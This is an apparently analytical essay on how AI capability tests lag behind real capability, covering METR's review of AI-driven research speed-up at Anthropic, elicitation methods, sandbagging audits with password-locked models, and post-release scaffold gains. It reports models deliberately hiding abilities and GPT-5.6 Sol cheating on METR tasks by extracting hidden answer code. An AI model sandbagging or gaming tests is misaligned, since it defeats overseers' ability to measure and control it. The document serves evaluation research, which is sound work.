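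### METR's finding on the speed of development at Anthropic

METR had already spent weeks examining Anthropic's data when the embedding arrangement began. That earlier project was separate, according to a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It concerned a threshold in Anthropic's own policy, which Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains is the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic said in its August Risk Report that it had not reached this threshold, and it invited METR to check.

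METR's work ran from 12 August to 29 October. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and internal documents on research done by AI. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

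The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, over time and compared the slopes before and after October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an estimate in a recent Anthropic system card, made without the newest internal models, was about 1.7. An outsider who sees only released models would get a lower figure, and would get it later.

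METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that number very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight, because staff had put little effort into them and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor.

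METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

The index alone is not conclusive. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR also acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The firmer conclusion therefore depends on METR's judgement of evidence that readers cannot see. Under the terms of the project, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that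 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers speed up. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own. His agreement gives the finding some support, because the finding put Anthropic at or near a line that the company had said it was below.

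The finding also changes the date on which Anthropic may have reached that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which serves as an early warning. The private version of Anthropic's report was less certain than the public one, which stated that the speed-up factor was not yet two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, the private version's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

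On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on the company's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The system card for Anthropic's newest released model, dated one day earlier, states with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the system card covers a single model and the filing covers the company's research as a whole.

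If METR is right that the pace of progress has doubled, a six-month testing interval now covers as much progress as twelve months did before October 2025. Across the range from 1.3 to 3, the equivalent is roughly eight to eighteen months. To keep the same amount of progress between rounds, a developer on a six-month schedule would have to test every three months, or every two at the top of the range. If each round takes four weeks, a developer testing every two months would be running a round about half the time.

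A trigger based on raw training compute would not have adjusted to this change, since METR ruled out faster compute growth as the cause. A trigger based on effective compute might have, if the company measured its efficiency gains accurately and soon enough. Only the company has the data to measure these gains, so an outside regulator would need access like METR's to know whether a round of tests was due.

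## What tests fail to draw out of a model

A developer can run every test on schedule and still miss a dangerous capability. Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but a failure may only mean that the tester wrote a poor prompt, stopped the test too early or used a version that refuses dangerous requests. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers to a representative set of questions, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the capability itself, as a French–English dictionary would in a translation test. To show that a model lacks a capability, a tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, which nobody can do by trying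 them one at a time.

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model did in a test and what it can do when better elicited. Failing to elicit a dangerous capability prolongs the testing lag. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim that omits how the model was elicited is a claim about only one testing configuration. Models may also recognise tests or underperform on them, although the 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute found no evidence of models trying to underperform without being prompted to.

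### The steps of elicitation

Testers first need a version of the model that will attempt the task. Developers train their products to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some answers. In a test score, a refusal looks the same as an inability. Charnock and colleagues describe two remedies: a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse, and access with the filters switched off. Testers who have only the public product get neither, and its usage limits may leave them with too few results to draw a conclusion.

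Prompting is the easiest way to improve a model's score, and the best-known example is telling GPT-3 to reason step by step. But its effects are erratic. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses, on several models. Different models responded to different prompts, and some prompts unrelated to the task also raised scores.

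Tools let a model run code, search files and check its own work. The software around the model, often called a scaffold, passes the results back and controls what the model sees next. For example, it can replace the early part of a long session with a summary, so the model can keep working when the full session is too long for it to process at once. Testers can also give the model more time or let it try again after a failure.

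Testers can fine-tune a model by training it further on the task, either showing it correct solutions or rewarding it for producing them. Unlike prompting, this changes the model's weights, so it can recover abilities that prompting has not revealed. Enough fine-tuning, however, will teach the model new abilities.

An expert can write the example solutions, tell the model which of its answers is right, or get it past a step where it is stuck. Getting stuck matters most in long tasks, because testers learn nothing about the stages the model never reached. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model got stuck partway through one of the simulated networks.

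### Larger budgets and repeated attempts

The best controlled evidence of what tests miss comes from varying how long a model may work, which testers usually limit by counting tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI and the testing firm Irregular in March 2026, reports hacking tests with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI could not say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold, and it had too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

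*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, extended the comparison beyond hacking. It tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task with the same scaffold and could submit many answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right. An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, except on HealthBench, where the best answer's score counted.

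The table gives averages across the six models, with gains in percentage points. The gains overlap, so they cannot be added together.

| Benchmark | Usual budget and larger budget, in tokens | Gain from the larger budget | Gain from repeated answers | One long attempt against ten shorter ones with the same total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million; 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 | 62.5%; 65.3% |
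| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000; 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 | 41.7%; 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million; 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 65.7%; 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million; 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 67.3%; 70.1% |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000; 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 50.1%; 78.4% |

On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly multiplied the average score by 1.71, which implies a rise from about 24% to about 42%. Feedback made much of the difference, as repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether it was right and 9.3 points when it did not.

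Raising the token budget brings only small gains on the two software benchmarks, partly because published tests of these skills already use large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the limit rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 1 million would have missed that gain.

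Models also varied widely around these averages. On FrontierMath the budget gain was 11.7 points plus or minus 11, and the study used only 12 of the benchmark's problems. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets but gained less from splitting a budget into many short attempts. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with a single long attempt. A developer therefore cannot measure the elicitation gap once and add the same correction to every later score. McFadyen and colleagues call their results a lower bound because they used one simple scaffold and did no fine-tuning.

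The gap looks larger when testers measure a model's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. AISI uses a success rate of 80% for its hacking tasks. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. At the frontier, the same change increased the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

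AISI had estimated that horizons measured at the smaller budget doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, going from 2 hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months. If a rule set its threshold at 14 hours, testers using the smaller budget would therefore detect the crossing about that much later than testers using the larger budget could have. The newest models have improved faster than the old trend, which would shorten the delay. The 14-hour figure is also uncertain, because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it in May 2026. By then the newest models were solving nearly all of the longest tasks even at the smaller budget, so testers could no longer use the suite to measure the limits of their ability.

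Larger budgets may matter less outside hacking. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains may stop at high budgets for some software engineering tasks.

### Recovering an ability that researchers hid

Budget experiments compare a weaker test with a stronger one, but nobody knows the model's true limit. Researchers can get around this by hiding a known ability and seeing how much of it testers recover. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models, most with about 7 billion parameters, to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

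Fine-tuning on good examples worked well. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single correct solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Solutions written by a weaker model recovered only part of the hidden performance, however many the researchers used. They noted that this makes Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 less reassuring, because those tests relied on examples from an earlier Claude.

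When the researchers had no good examples and could only reward correct answers, they still recovered most of the model's ability to write code and find errors in code. They did much worse on mathematics, because the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward. Testers would face the same problem with a model whose hidden ability exceeded their own, since they could not write good examples and might not recognise good answers.

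Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, ran a harder test in which the testers did not know which models had a hidden ability. One team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability, and another team had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. The testers classified one of the five correctly. They said they were confident that only one model should be deployed, and that model was hiding an ability.

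The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct solution revealed the hidden ability of the model they had recommended, and they ended up classifying two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time before trying this on the hacking test, where the other model hid its ability. The researchers ran that experiment afterwards. On the same 78 hacking challenges, the best prompting raised that model's ordinary score by 8 percentage points, the password raised it by 13, and training on one solution raised it by about 35.

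The last figure shows how hard it is to measure a model's true ability. The training added about 22 points more than the researchers had hidden, so it must have improved the model as well as restoring the hidden ability. Some models with no hidden ability also gained about 10 points on other tests. A rise after fine-tuning therefore does not prove that an ability was hidden. Whether the ability was hidden or new matters less for a halt rule, which depends on whether someone with a similar budget could get the same result, and a thief could easily train the model on one example.

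Neither experiment can show how often ordinary tests miss a dangerous capability, because the researchers hid the abilities deliberately. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover. Taylor's team tested only ten models, five of them in a practice round, and used a single team of testers.

### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Even strong elicitation can produce a score that nobody knows how to interpret. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks at a 50% success rate (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

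| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the low end of the range, a horizon of 11.3 hours, is about the same as that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, while the high end, 270 hours, is nearly seven working weeks.

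Each way of scoring cheating attempts has a flaw. Counting them as failures assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly, which the test didn't establish. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it never did. Leaving them out removed all the data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It also noted that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a different test might have given a different spread of figures.

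If a halt rule had set its threshold at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it under METR's standard method and above it under the other two. A rule that relies on such a measurement must specify beforehand how to score cheating. It also needs a default for results too uncertain to use, or the developer will choose how to interpret them after seeing the numbers.

METR nevertheless concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable evidence, but a trend is a poor guide to a sudden jump. OpenAI also had to approve the published account, although METR reported that this did not change any of its conclusions.

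### What a developer must show before calling a low score safe

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the assumptions behind a reassuring test. For an existing model there are three:

- The evaluators have considered every way in which the model could cause serious harm. A test of network break-ins, for instance, provides no evidence about weapons advice.
- The test tasks are necessary steps towards that harm, so a model that fails them cannot do the dangerous thing by another route.
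- The evaluators have elicited the model's ability well enough.

How thoroughly evaluators must draw out a model's abilities depends on the danger. If the concern is criminals misusing the model, Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify assuming that evaluators drew out enough by giving them more access than any criminal would have, such as fine-tuning access and a version without safety training. If the concern is a model acting on its own, evaluators must get close to the limit of its ability, and Barnett and Thiergart saw no way to justify a claim that evaluators had done so.

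Claims about future models depend on seven more assumptions. Many safety plans rely on precursors, weaker abilities that developers expect to appear before the dangerous one. These plans assume that evaluators have foreseen the next model's threats, chosen precursors that the dangerous ability requires, and tested for them with valid tasks and strong elicitation. They also assume that the gap in training between the precursor and the dangerous ability is long enough for a scheduled test to fall within it, that evaluators track everything that makes models more capable, and that their forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart thought that nobody could yet justify the assumption about the gap, because nobody could predict its size or be sure that it existed.

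METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model with an estimated 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, was a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. That judgement depended partly on OpenAI having made no risky changes to the model's architecture, its training incentives or the resources it could use. If OpenAI had made any such change, the same score would have been much less reassuring.

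Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, have outside experts review them, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, so a weak test could no longer count as evidence of safety. But they also say that many of the assumptions cannot currently be well justified, so a strict version of the rule would probably stop most frontier training immediately. One could see that as an objection to the rule or as its purpose, depending on how dangerous one thinks the next model is.

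### Whether strong elicitation overstates the danger

The opposite worry is that testers who push a model to its limit will overestimate what real users could get from it. The evidence from biology supports this. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts using a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But when 153 people did laboratory work, access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed its stages. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and the models are now more than a year old, but it shows that a good written plan does not guarantee a finished product.

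Tests can also overstate what a model can do in practice. AISI warns that its simulated networks are easier targets than real ones because they lack some security features. McFadyen and colleagues found that success rates fell on most benchmarks when models had no feedback and only their first or last answer was scored. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A user who cannot tell which answer is right would do worse than the test suggests.

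A halt rule has to guard against skilled attackers and thieves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Google DeepMind, recommends that testers try about as hard as a motivated bad actor would to draw out a model's capabilities. This includes fine-tuning, since anyone who steals a model can easily remove its safeguards that way. The paper also allows for people finding better techniques after release.

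Cost does little to protect against such people, at least in hacking. In AISI's March tests, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550. A hacker also doesn't need an expert to pick out the right answer, because an attack either works or fails. McFadyen and colleagues similarly say that telling a model whether it is right is most realistic for tasks that something outside the model can check, such as by running code. Biology has no such quick check, and someone still has to do the laboratory work. The worry about overstatement is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for hacking. It is weakest for a model acting on its own inside the developer, where it doesn't depend on a user's skill and the developer may give it a larger budget than any tester would.

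McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets, because the high end indicates what a well-resourced actor could do and the low end what almost anyone could. A halt rule could then name the actor it is meant to stop and use the scores for that actor's budget. Even the high end is only a minimum of what the model can do, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating every evaluation result as a lower bound and keeping a conservative safety margin.

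*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* concedes that testers have no clear stopping point, because there is always some way to improve a model's score. AISI is trying to define a minimum budget for an informative test by checking whether a model solves harder tasks when given more tokens. By that standard, its own tests of Mythos Preview ended too early, because the model's performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens.

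## Capabilities found or added after release

Pre-release tests use only the methods that exist when testers run them. Anything more that the same model can later do is a post-release gain. Sometimes users discover an ability that was in the weights all along, which means the model crossed the threshold before release and every test missed it. In other cases, somebody creates the ability by giving the model a new tool, a better scaffold or further training, so the model crosses the threshold after release.

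Users discover abilities partly because so many people use the models. ChatGPT gained a million users within five days, and Centre for Future Generations' *AI governance challenges part 1* quotes Amodei's remark that a company must deploy a model to a million people to discover some of what it can do. The article's own examples are harmless. For instance, when two researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it defined "distribute".

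It is hard to tell whether a new scaffold has revealed an ability the model already had or added one. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) compares an old scaffold with an improved one by giving both many attempts at each task. If the old scaffold eventually succeeds, the new one has only made success more frequent. If it never does, the new scaffold appears to have widened the range of tasks the model can do. The answer depends on the number of attempts, because the old scaffold may fail a task fifty times and solve it on the hundredth. On two benchmarks, improved scaffolds roughly matched or beat a larger model or more reasoning effort overall, but did not beat them on the hardest tasks.

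### What chain-of-thought prompting changed

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3, showed that putting solved examples in the prompt raised the model's score on a trivia test from 64.3% to 71.2%. Those examples contained only questions and answers. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a prompt for arithmetic problems with eight solved examples that also included the intermediate steps. The model then wrote out its own steps before answering, with no change to its weights.

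The table gives results on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

| Model | Examples with answers only | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Codex, OpenAI's model for code | 19.7% | 63.1% |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| LaMDA, 8 billion parameters | 3.2% | 1.6% |

The previous best score was 55%, from a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 paired with a second model that checked its answers. When a model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, or reasoned only after answering, it did about as well as with ordinary prompting, so the gain did not come from extra computation alone.

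The gains were uneven. The largest GPT-3 gained 31 points on GSM8K and one point on another set of word problems, but lost six points on a test of common sense. Finding the right prompt also took luck. Two co-authors failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a list of five items, while a third wrote one that worked perfectly.

The chain-of-thought paper appeared twenty months after the GPT-3 paper, but that gap does not reliably measure how long the ability went unnoticed. Wei and colleagues tested a later version of GPT-3, which they presumed OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, so they did not show how much chain-of-thought prompting would have improved the 2020 model. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., May 2022) reported large gains from adding the sentence "Let's think step by step", with no examples.

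### Measuring a gain in training compute

Percentage points on one benchmark cannot be compared with points on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement in score. A gain of 5 from a new tool means that the tool raised the model's score on that benchmark as much as training with five times the compute would have.

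Researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat the largest GPT-3 on tests of facts and mathematics, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute. On those tests, the fine-tuning therefore improved Toolformer by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. It brought roughly no gain on translation, even though Toolformer had a translation tool.

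| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time training cost, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | over 9 on many benchmarks | none |
| Web browsing (WebGPT) | over 13 on answering questions | about 0.01% |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many other tasks | about 0.31% |

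Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some above 20. The individual figures are rough, because the team ran no experiments and relied on papers whose researchers had reason to choose flattering benchmarks. A very high figure may only mean that extra training compute barely helps on that task. The measure doesn't work for many agent scaffolds, because a bare model cannot attempt the task. Gains from several improvements probably don't multiply when combined.

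The low cost of these improvements matters more to a regulator than the exact gain. Davidson and colleagues put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million. An improvement costing 1% of that would take $500,000, and one costing 0.01% would take $5,000, so far more people can improve a frontier model than can train one. Rules based on training compute would miss most of these improvements. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations and then improved by the equivalent of five times more training compute would match a model at the threshold on the tasks concerned, but would still fall below it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that the Act regulates "models" rather than "systems", a gap that the drafters of the Code of Practice were then trying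 to close.

### Gains on models from 2025 and 2026

The clearest recent measurement of a capability added after release comes from tests of Google's *AI co-mathematician* (2026), which uses Gemini 3.1 Pro to run several lines of investigation in parallel, with tools and compulsory rounds of review. The research organisation Epoch AI tested it on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, entering the problems itself so that the developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone had solved 19%. It solved three problems that no previously tested system had solved, and failed on two that others had solved. The paper appeared in May 2026, and the base model had been available since March at the latest.

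GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 date from July 2026. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports that by October, scaffolds (or harnesses) built under human direction had brought both to a score of 100 on the public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games. That gain took at most three months, but people could study the public games while building the scaffolds, so the score may overstate how well these systems would do on new games.

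Models can also build scaffolds themselves, with mixed results. In an experiment in the same study, models wrote and revised 27 series of scaffolds, whose performance ranged from zero to nearly perfect. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), scaffolds written by AI models raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini by 17 to 31 points with its weights unchanged. The gain was 17 to 22 points when GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own scaffolds. Part of the improvement came from exploiting regularities in the benchmark and would not carry over to a real attack.

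It is unclear whether better models gain less from advanced scaffolds. In *Beyond the Model* (2026), the advantage of more advanced scaffolds over a minimal one on software tasks shrank from 10.4 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 7.5 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 5.6 for Claude 4 Opus. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests this is because developers increasingly train models inside agent scaffolds, which leaves less for a later scaffold to add. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), a study of general assistant tasks, had predicted the same pattern. But the choice of scaffold moved one model's score by up to 28 points, and the most capable model gained most on the harder tasks, as *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) reports.

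New versions of a scaffold don't reliably improve a model's performance. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) tested 35 successive releases of one coding scaffold, Qwen Code CLI, with the same model on 50 software tasks. Some early versions beat later ones, and some later versions used more than twice as many tokens and tool calls without solving proportionally more tasks. Post-release gains therefore seem to come in occasional jumps, so a regulator cannot assume a steady monthly rate.

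### Open-weight models

When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can monitor its use, block risky tools, limit access or withdraw it. The developer loses all of these controls with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Anyone with a copy can train it further, and nobody can recall the copies.

Companies already openly do further training on released models. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer continued pre-training the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 on data that was mostly code, then applied reinforcement learning. A criminal group with enough money and skill could use the same methods for harmful purposes.

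OpenAI tried to measure that risk before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model on biology tasks with web browsing and on hacking contests, to make it as capable as possible in each. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model below the company's "High" danger level in both fields. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached that level.

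This test gives much better evidence than a test of the model as shipped, because few attackers have OpenAI's training tools. But it covers only the methods of August 2025 and cannot rule out better ones. Stelling and colleagues quote a similar limit from a framework in which a developer promises to test with the tools and scaffolding "in the current ecosystem". The developer of a closed model can repeat such a test later and act on the result. If the model is open-weight, the regulator can still learn from a later test that it has crossed a threshold, but a halt rule can no longer stop people from using it.

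### Models that learn during use

Most current models have fixed weights once released, but a model with continual learning would keep updating its weights from the data it processes in use. According to *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025), no laboratory had released a general-purpose model that did this as of December 2025, although the coding company Cursor was updating its Tab model several times a day. One obstacle is that learning new tasks tends to damage old skills. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a model could lose its safety training in the same way.

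If a model keeps learning after release, a pre-release test would describe only its starting point. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a pharmaceutical company or university laboratory whose daily work slowly and unintentionally adds to a model's ability to help with biological weapons. Each customer could end up with a different model, and each model could cross a danger threshold on a different date. A regulator would need either continuous monitoring of individual copies, which raises privacy problems, or limits on what a model may learn. Monitoring would be much harder if customers kept their copies on their own computers.

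### Dating a crossing when the system changes

A rule based only on a model's weights can miss or misdate an ability added later. Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 March and careful tests put it below the threshold. On 1 September somebody publishes a scaffold that raises the same model above the threshold, and the developer finds this in its next full test, on 1 December. The testing lag is 91 days. If the rule relies on the March result because the weights have not changed, it never records a crossing. If it backdates the crossing to 1 March, it gives a lag of 275 days, including 184 days before the ability existed.

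For an ability that was discovered rather than added, 275 days is the right figure. If the September discovery was a prompt that anyone could have typed in March, an expert could have elicited the ability in March. Regulators investigating a late discovery would have to work out whether the ability was found or added, and the old scaffold's results over many attempts are about the best evidence they could get.

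Applying the threshold to the whole system (the weights together with the tools, scaffold and computing budget) gives the right date in both cases, but a test result is then no longer valid once any of these changes. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) argues that company frameworks test models with good scaffolds but schedule new assessments mostly around training events, so they miss changes that an agent makes to its own scaffold between assessments. For example, an agent might write a script for testing its changes in isolation and reuse it to make fixes that it could not previously check. The paper proposes an experiment to show whether such changes widen what a fixed model can do, but the experiment has not been run. Google's result on FrontierMath suggests that such changes can, at least in mathematics.

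### Whether every release becomes provisional

One objection to retesting a model after every change is that developers could never call it approved. Customers who build on a model want a settled answer, and *In-Cell Learning* (2026) notes that benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside sign-offs all refer to one specific set of weights. The paper describes losing that certification as a bigger drawback of learning during use than the computing time. Retesting could also become impossible in practice. If a full evaluation takes four weeks, evaluating all 35 releases of Qwen Code CLI one after another would take 980 days, and many of those evaluations would have found no improvement.

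Medical regulators also have to deal with products that change after approval. In 2023 the American, Canadian and British medical device regulators published joint principles on "predetermined change control plans" (cited in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, 2025). In such a plan, a manufacturer lists the software changes it expects to make and how it will check each one, so that it does not need new approval every time. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes a proposal to update clinical AI under the rules of a continuing trial and monitor it constantly, instead of relying on a single fixed evaluation. The paper also recommends limited rollouts, with stopping criteria that the developer sets beforehand.

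An AI developer could do something similar, running a short automated test for each new scaffold and a full evaluation when scores jump, the model gets a new kind of tool, or the developer trains it further. This would cost far less than 35 full evaluations, though short tests miss more. The plan would also need fixed dates for retesting, because someone outside the company may publish a better prompting method that no developer had listed.

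GPT-3's history suggests that a one-time approval would not have been final, contrary to another assumption behind the objection. Nobody testing the model in 2020 could have ruled out capabilities that a new way of prompting would later reveal. The EU's Code of Practice partly reflects this by requiring regular updates to the reports on the most capable models. The argument is weakest for open-weight models, because a regulator that withdraws its approval cannot recall the copies already released.

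## Calculating how late a test notices a crossing

Long gaps between tests, poor elicitation and abilities discovered after release can all leave an AI system more dangerous than its tests have shown. In a 2024 preprint, Bova and colleagues built a probability model of the difference between actual and tested danger. They use it to calculate the chance that tests miss a crossing altogether and, when tests catch one, how far past the threshold the system has already moved. The model covers only the testing lag, so delays in recognition, reporting and assessment would add to its figures.

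### How the model works

The model places danger on a single scale from 0 to 10, and each test targets one point on it. A system whose true danger is 7 fails every test above 7. It may pass or fail any test below 7, because tests are imperfect. Evaluators estimate the system's danger as the highest level at which it has passed a test.

Test sensitivity, written k, is the rate per level at which tests reveal danger that is present. If k is 0.5 and one level is divided into ten slices, the tests in each slice have about a 5% chance (0.5 × 0.1) of revealing the danger, so the chance that they reveal nothing across the whole level is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. As the slices get thinner, this chance approaches e^(−0.5), or about 61%. In general, tests of sensitivity k reveal nothing across x levels with probability e^(−kx). If sensitivity varies along the scale, kx is replaced by the sum of each stretch's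 sensitivity times its width.

Applying this formula to the levels between the threshold and the system's true danger gives the chance of a missed crossing. Sensitivity below the threshold does not affect the result, because passing a test at level 4 does not show that a system has reached a threshold at level 5.

### The worked example

Bova and colleagues give an example comparing two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. Danger rises by one level per period, and the threshold is 5. They chose the numbers only for illustration. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5, inferred from the paper's results, reproduce its figures.

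The sensitive tests detect the crossing 0.5 periods late on average, and the weak ones about 1.5 periods late. The tests miss the crossing entirely if the system's danger rises from 5 to 10, the end of the scale, without the system passing any test pitched above 5. The probability of this is e^(−0.5 × 5), or 0.08, for the weak tests (the paper gives it as just under 0.1) and e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, for the sensitive ones.

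The weak tests also understate danger at every level. High on the scale, the average shortfall settles at 1/k, which is half a level for the sensitive tests and two levels for the weak ones. On the weak tests, a system at level 8 would look, on average, like one at level 6.

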